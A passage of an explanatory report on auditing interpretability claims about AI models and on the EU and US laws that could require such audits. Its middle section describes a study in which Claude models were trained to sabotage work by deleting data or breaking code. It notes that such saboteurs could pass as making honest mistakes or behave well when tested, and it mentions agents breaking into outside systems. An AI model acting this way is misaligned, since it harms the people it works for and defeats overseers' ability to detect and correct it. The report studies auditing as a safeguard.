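The 16 combinations come from four replacement values for F, two choices of which tokens to change, and two ways of sampling the output. Running all of them on 2,000 requests would give reviewers 32,000 programs to read. The auditor therefore uses only the 110 requests that produced flaws, which cuts the total to 1,760.

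The first pass is uncertain because, if the 18 surviving flaws are all among the original 110, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true fall of only about 77%. The company then passes if the 80% it registered applies to the estimate and fails if it applies to the lower bound, so it has to specify which before anyone sees the data.

The auditor then looks for whatever produces the 18 surviving flaws. Suppose a search with F switched off finds a component G, and ablating both F and G stops all 10 of the file-upload flaws and one of the other eight. The auditor should report that seven flaws remain unexplained, since this limits what the company can say about removal.

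The company might dispute the results by arguing that file-upload flaws are a different behaviour and should never have counted. That may be true, but the company would have to register a narrower claim and test it on new requests. Otherwise it could exclude every failure after the fact. It might also object that setting F to zero, as both failed combinations did, pushed the model into an unnatural state. The auditor can check this by counting how many of the programs written in those runs work. If the share that work fell from 94% to 70%, the objection is reasonable.

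The published report should include both sides' explanations, all 16 results, and the claim that the evidence supports. In this case, the company could say only that holding F at its average prevents most, but not all, hidden flaws in Python web-server code, except in file uploads, where at least one other component produces them.

### Making interpretability auditable

Lan and colleagues work through a similar audit of an imaginary medical model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers say they have used activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditor fixes the model version, reads the prompts, confirms that changing the symptoms changes the model's answer, and reproduces the main charts on new prompts. The claim passes these checks, but the researchers' scoring method measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When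 the auditor compares "urgent" with "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components turn out to have little effect or the opposite effect.

For example, a patch might raise the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and that of "not urgent" from 40% to 60%, while making irrelevant words less likely. The researchers' score would improve by half, but the model would still be twice as likely to answer "not urgent". In the imaginary case, the auditor rejects the central claim even though the researchers did everything else well. An auditor who only reran their code would have got the same score and missed the mistake.

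Lan and colleagues want a public platform rather than a finished standard. Researchers would use it to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that would not fill a paper, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. One of their reasons is a dispute over how small networks learn a type of abstract arithmetic. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions, and it took a third study to establish that both were partly right. The platform would also record what each claim depends on, so that if one result fails, readers can find the others that relied on it. Its value would depend on researchers using it, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited any users.

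They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written claim about a circuit against ten guidelines, such as whether it reports evidence of necessity. A sample explanation of the "Mary and John" circuit met eight. It did not mention repeating the search with different random seeds or exploring ties between equally good connections. The tool needs no access to the developer's model, so a regulator could use it to sort through many filings. But it checks only what the developer has written, so a developer could pass by describing badly run experiments.

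### How often would an auditor be wrong?

An auditor's approval means little if the auditor often approves false claims. Anthropic tested its own auditing in January 2026, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

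Bowman classified all five correctly. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%, though the benign models showed some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up. Coin tosses would get all five right only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five models are too few to measure error rates. At 95% confidence, three catches out of three are compatible with missing up to 63% of such saboteurs, and two correct clearances are compatible with wrongly flagging up to 78% of benign models.

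On its own, the automated agent caught only one of the three. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its overall summaries omitted them, and averaging the scores obscured them among many milder oddities. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor of F should likewise read the worst cases instead of relying on an average.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that their saboteur models were overt. The researchers had not trained the models to hide, and some of the models stated their intentions in their private reasoning. A model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes, or behaved well whenever it suspected a test, would be harder to catch.

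In the exercise, Bowman had to decide from a model's behaviour whether it was dangerous, whereas an auditor of F has to decide whether a claim about a model's internal workings is true. A comparable exercise would give auditors a series of models, each with a claim about what causes a flaw. True claims would name a cause the organisers had planted. False claims would name a feature that merely accompanies the flaw, or omit a backup cause the organisers had also planted. If an auditor rejected all of 12 false claims, the rate of wrongly accepting such claims could still be as high as 22%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 60 false claims, all rejected. The exercise would need true claims as well, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

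### European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, summarises the main powers:

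- Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can run its own evaluations of a model.
- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures.

The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

If a developer relied on feature F to show that its model was safe, the AI Office could probably request the prompts, code and logs under Article 91. Article 92 also allows the Commission to seek access to the model through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. It does not mention weights or internal activity. "Other suitable technical means" might include supervised white-box access, though a developer could contest that reading.

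The AI Office has started by requesting documents. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

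Most providers are expected to show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice. Martino Lena points out that the code requires providers to justify some of their safety criteria but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but no such protocols exist for localization results.

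The rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring an explanation of how a system works. Mahale quotes Annex IV, which requires technical documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system" and the measures that help people interpret its outputs. It doesn't require a circuit or an ablation, and Lan and colleagues note that official guidance acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how much transparency a provider owes. These duties have also been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). National authorities will do much of the enforcement. The company's coding model would probably not count as high-risk merely because it writes code, so Annex IV is unlikely to apply to the claim about F.

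### American law

The United States had no general federal AI law as of early November 2026, but three states had passed laws for developers of the largest models. The first was California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the California approach trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It also treats the level of detail in developers' safety frameworks as an open question. The required detail could include an explanation of how strong internal evidence must be.

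New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether safeguards work. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so giving auditors early access would not trigger the duties that come with a release.

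The same bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The statement "we took F out, so Y is gone" might break this rule if hidden flaws in the company's code could contribute to a catastrophe, because the company's own tests had found surviving flaws. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish but must keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help a later investigation.

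Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted report. Such an audit might confirm that the developer ran the ablations its framework promised, but it would not necessarily establish that F causes the flaws.

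Federal action is less settled. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions an executive order that created a voluntary regime for frontier models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

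| Rules | When they apply | What outsiders can obtain or check | Standard for internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, and the Commission's own tests of the model | None apparent |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Documents on the system's general logic | General wording only |
| California | Since January 2026 | Published frameworks and reports | None apparent |
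| New York | January 2027 | Published frameworks and reports | None apparent |
| Illinois | Mostly January 2027; audits from January 2028 | As above, plus a yearly compliance audit | None apparent |

### Do auditors have the skills and independence?

Few people can run the audit of F, and many of them work for AI developers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They are responsible for many models and many kinds of risk, and a thorough audit of one feature could occupy several of them for weeks.

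Regulators can use outside experts. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models. New York is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to assess advanced systems and help review developers' frameworks. It plans to bring together more than 80 researchers, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Having many researchers does not establish competence, but a blind exercise in which teams look for causes planted in a model would show which teams can do this work.

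Independence is harder to secure. Illinois bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. People also move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. The Carnegie report discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This doesn't mean either of them was biased, and strict rules against such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts. A regulator could instead assign auditors and require them to publish their data, so that a second team could check the result.

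Access is a more immediate problem because much of it still depends on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and committed to embedding outside evaluators a few days later. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would make access less dependent on the companies' decisions. But auditors who work beside a developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions.

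### Would standards come too early?

A legal standard could lock in methods that researchers are about to abandon. If a regulator had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, developers might now be submitting features that work no better than single neurons. A standard could also standardize a less important part of the analysis. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, but the performance measure had the largest effect on what analysts would have told a regulator.

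AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Martino Lena also doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards. She proposes a public list of the points where developers must make a judgement, such as when to stop testing. Developers would disclose what they decided at each point and why, and the AI Office could compare their answers.

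Lan and colleagues reply that an immature field can still agree on a few minimum practices. They expect general methods such as patching and steering to outlast specific tools, much as good programming practice has outlived many programming tools. They want guidelines that researchers can revise at any time, and they say nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tried it in practice. They also think starting early would reveal disagreements while the literature is still small enough to organise.

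Their example from biology suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The MIAME standard of 2001 specifies what researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. A similar rule for localization could require developers to register claims, name the component and checkpoint, disclose failed searches and keep the material an auditor would need. It would not require anyone to use autoencoders, neurons or a particular ablation.

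A developer could accurately disclose weak evidence and still rely on it. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for monitoring, removal or diagnosis, and the threshold will have to change as methods improve. Auditors who begin work in Illinois in 2028 will face this problem because the law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and none exist yet for interpretability.
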